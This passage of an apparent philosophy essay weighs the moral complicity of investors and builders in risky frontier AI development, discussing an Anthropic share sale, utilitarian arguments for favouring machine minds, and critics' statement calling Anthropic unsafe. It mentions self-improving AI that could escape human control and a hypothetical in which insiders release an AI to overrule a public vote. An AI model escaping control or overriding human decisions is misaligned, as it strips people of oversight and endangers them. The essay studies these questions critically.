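With Anthropic's share sale in November 2026, a much larger group faced a version of this question. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, the sale raised more than $81 billion, the most of any initial public offering. The prospectus warned that AI could end humanity. An investor who had read it could accept that risk for herself but not for her neighbours.

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people who intentionally take part in a collective harm are accountable for it, even if their own contribution made no difference. Hundreds of bombers attacked Dresden in 1945, and the firestorm would have been much the same without any one of them, but Kutz thinks the crews were still accountable for what they did together. On his view, a small investor can't escape responsibility merely because she contributed little or because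 someone else would have bought her shares. Her responsibility is limited, and falls far short of making her liable to attack. It is weaker still for someone whose pension fund bought the shares, or who bought them from another shareholder and so gave the company no new money.

It is also harder for investors than for safety researchers to claim that they do good from within, because the company can spend their money on larger models as easily as on safety. An investor would have to argue that the world is safer if this company is richer than its rivals.

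### Utilitarians in the laboratories

So far the excuse has been that the danger exists anyway. *Suicidal Compassion*, a guest essay published by AI Frontiers in September 2026, warns that some builders might accept the danger for a different reason. It argues that many influential people in AI lean towards utilitarianism, which gives no special weight to humans. If AI systems could feel far more pleasure than people do, with fewer resources, the theory would favour giving them nearly everything.

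The essay cites a paper in which the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss a compromise that leaves humans 0.01% of all resources. It also describes a hypothetical case in which the public votes to keep humans in charge, but utilitarians inside a company release an AI system to overrule the vote for the sake of future machines.

This argument has some force when applied to utilitarians, who have no constraint against gambling with everyone's life for a large enough gain. Threshold deontologists do have one, and they can add Michael Moore's view that averting a horror does more to justify a wrong than creating extra happiness does. Releasing the system would kill or endanger existing people to benefit minds that don't yet exist, so it is very unlike the ticking bomb case, where the wrong is meant to avert a horror.

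The evidence about the companies is much weaker. AI Frontiers relies heavily on who shared a house with whom, who married whom, and who has ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and includes many people who aren't utilitarians. It also quotes one person's guess, from the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch, that about 10% of AI professionals would be comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior. The essay concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction. It still describes utilitarian influence as an insider threat and calls on the government to block it, which comes close to excluding people from jobs for their moral philosophy.

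Utilitarians also have a reply. Bostrom argued in 2003 that because the future could be so long, cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. A utilitarian who accepts this should be especially unwilling to rush. The reply is only partial, because the future Bostrom wants to protect need not be human. But nobody yet knows whether AI systems can feel anything, and a utilitarian who replaced humanity with machines that turned out to feel nothing would have destroyed everything she valued.

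### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and urges people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, also accused Anthropic of dropping its unilateral commitments to pause and of lobbying to weaken safety bills.

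More than 1,000 people had signed within a week. They include Kutz and Jeff McMahan, whose work on complicity and liability is relevant to the charge, but also people who want AI built as fast as possible. Signatories can agree that Anthropic is hypocritical without agreeing that AI is dangerous, so the number of signatures is weak evidence about whether the company makes extinction more likely.

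Anthropic defends itself by saying that it is creating "a race to the top on safety". In Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026), a spokesperson says the company wants to show it can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that other companies have to compete on safety too. It gave up its promise to pause alone because it thought pausing alone would put it behind without making the world much safer. If the race to the top works, Anthropic could bring its rivals' risk down, as the careful company in the example had to do. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. Zvi Mowshowitz takes a position between these in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), observing that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough.

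The statement singles out Anthropic because the company presents itself as the safe one. But if hypocrisy were the main wrong, a company could avoid blame by never mentioning the danger, and Clifford's shipowner shows why that shouldn't work. Because Anthropic has warned of the danger, it can't say that it didn't know. Its warnings also give the public information that a quieter company would have kept to itself.

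In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares says he isn't sure whether it is moral to build a technology that may end the world because one can do it more safely than others. He is sure that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. Outsiders can use this duty to test a company's excuse that others would build superintelligence anyway. If that is the *only* reason the company builds it, the company loses nothing it claims to value by promising to stop if the others stop. Michaël Trazzi asked Google DeepMind for this promise during his hunger strike. Amodei's call in September for companies and countries to pace AI development together is consistent with the excuse, but lobbying to weaken safety laws that would bind every competitor is not, if the Center for AI Safety is right that Anthropic did so.
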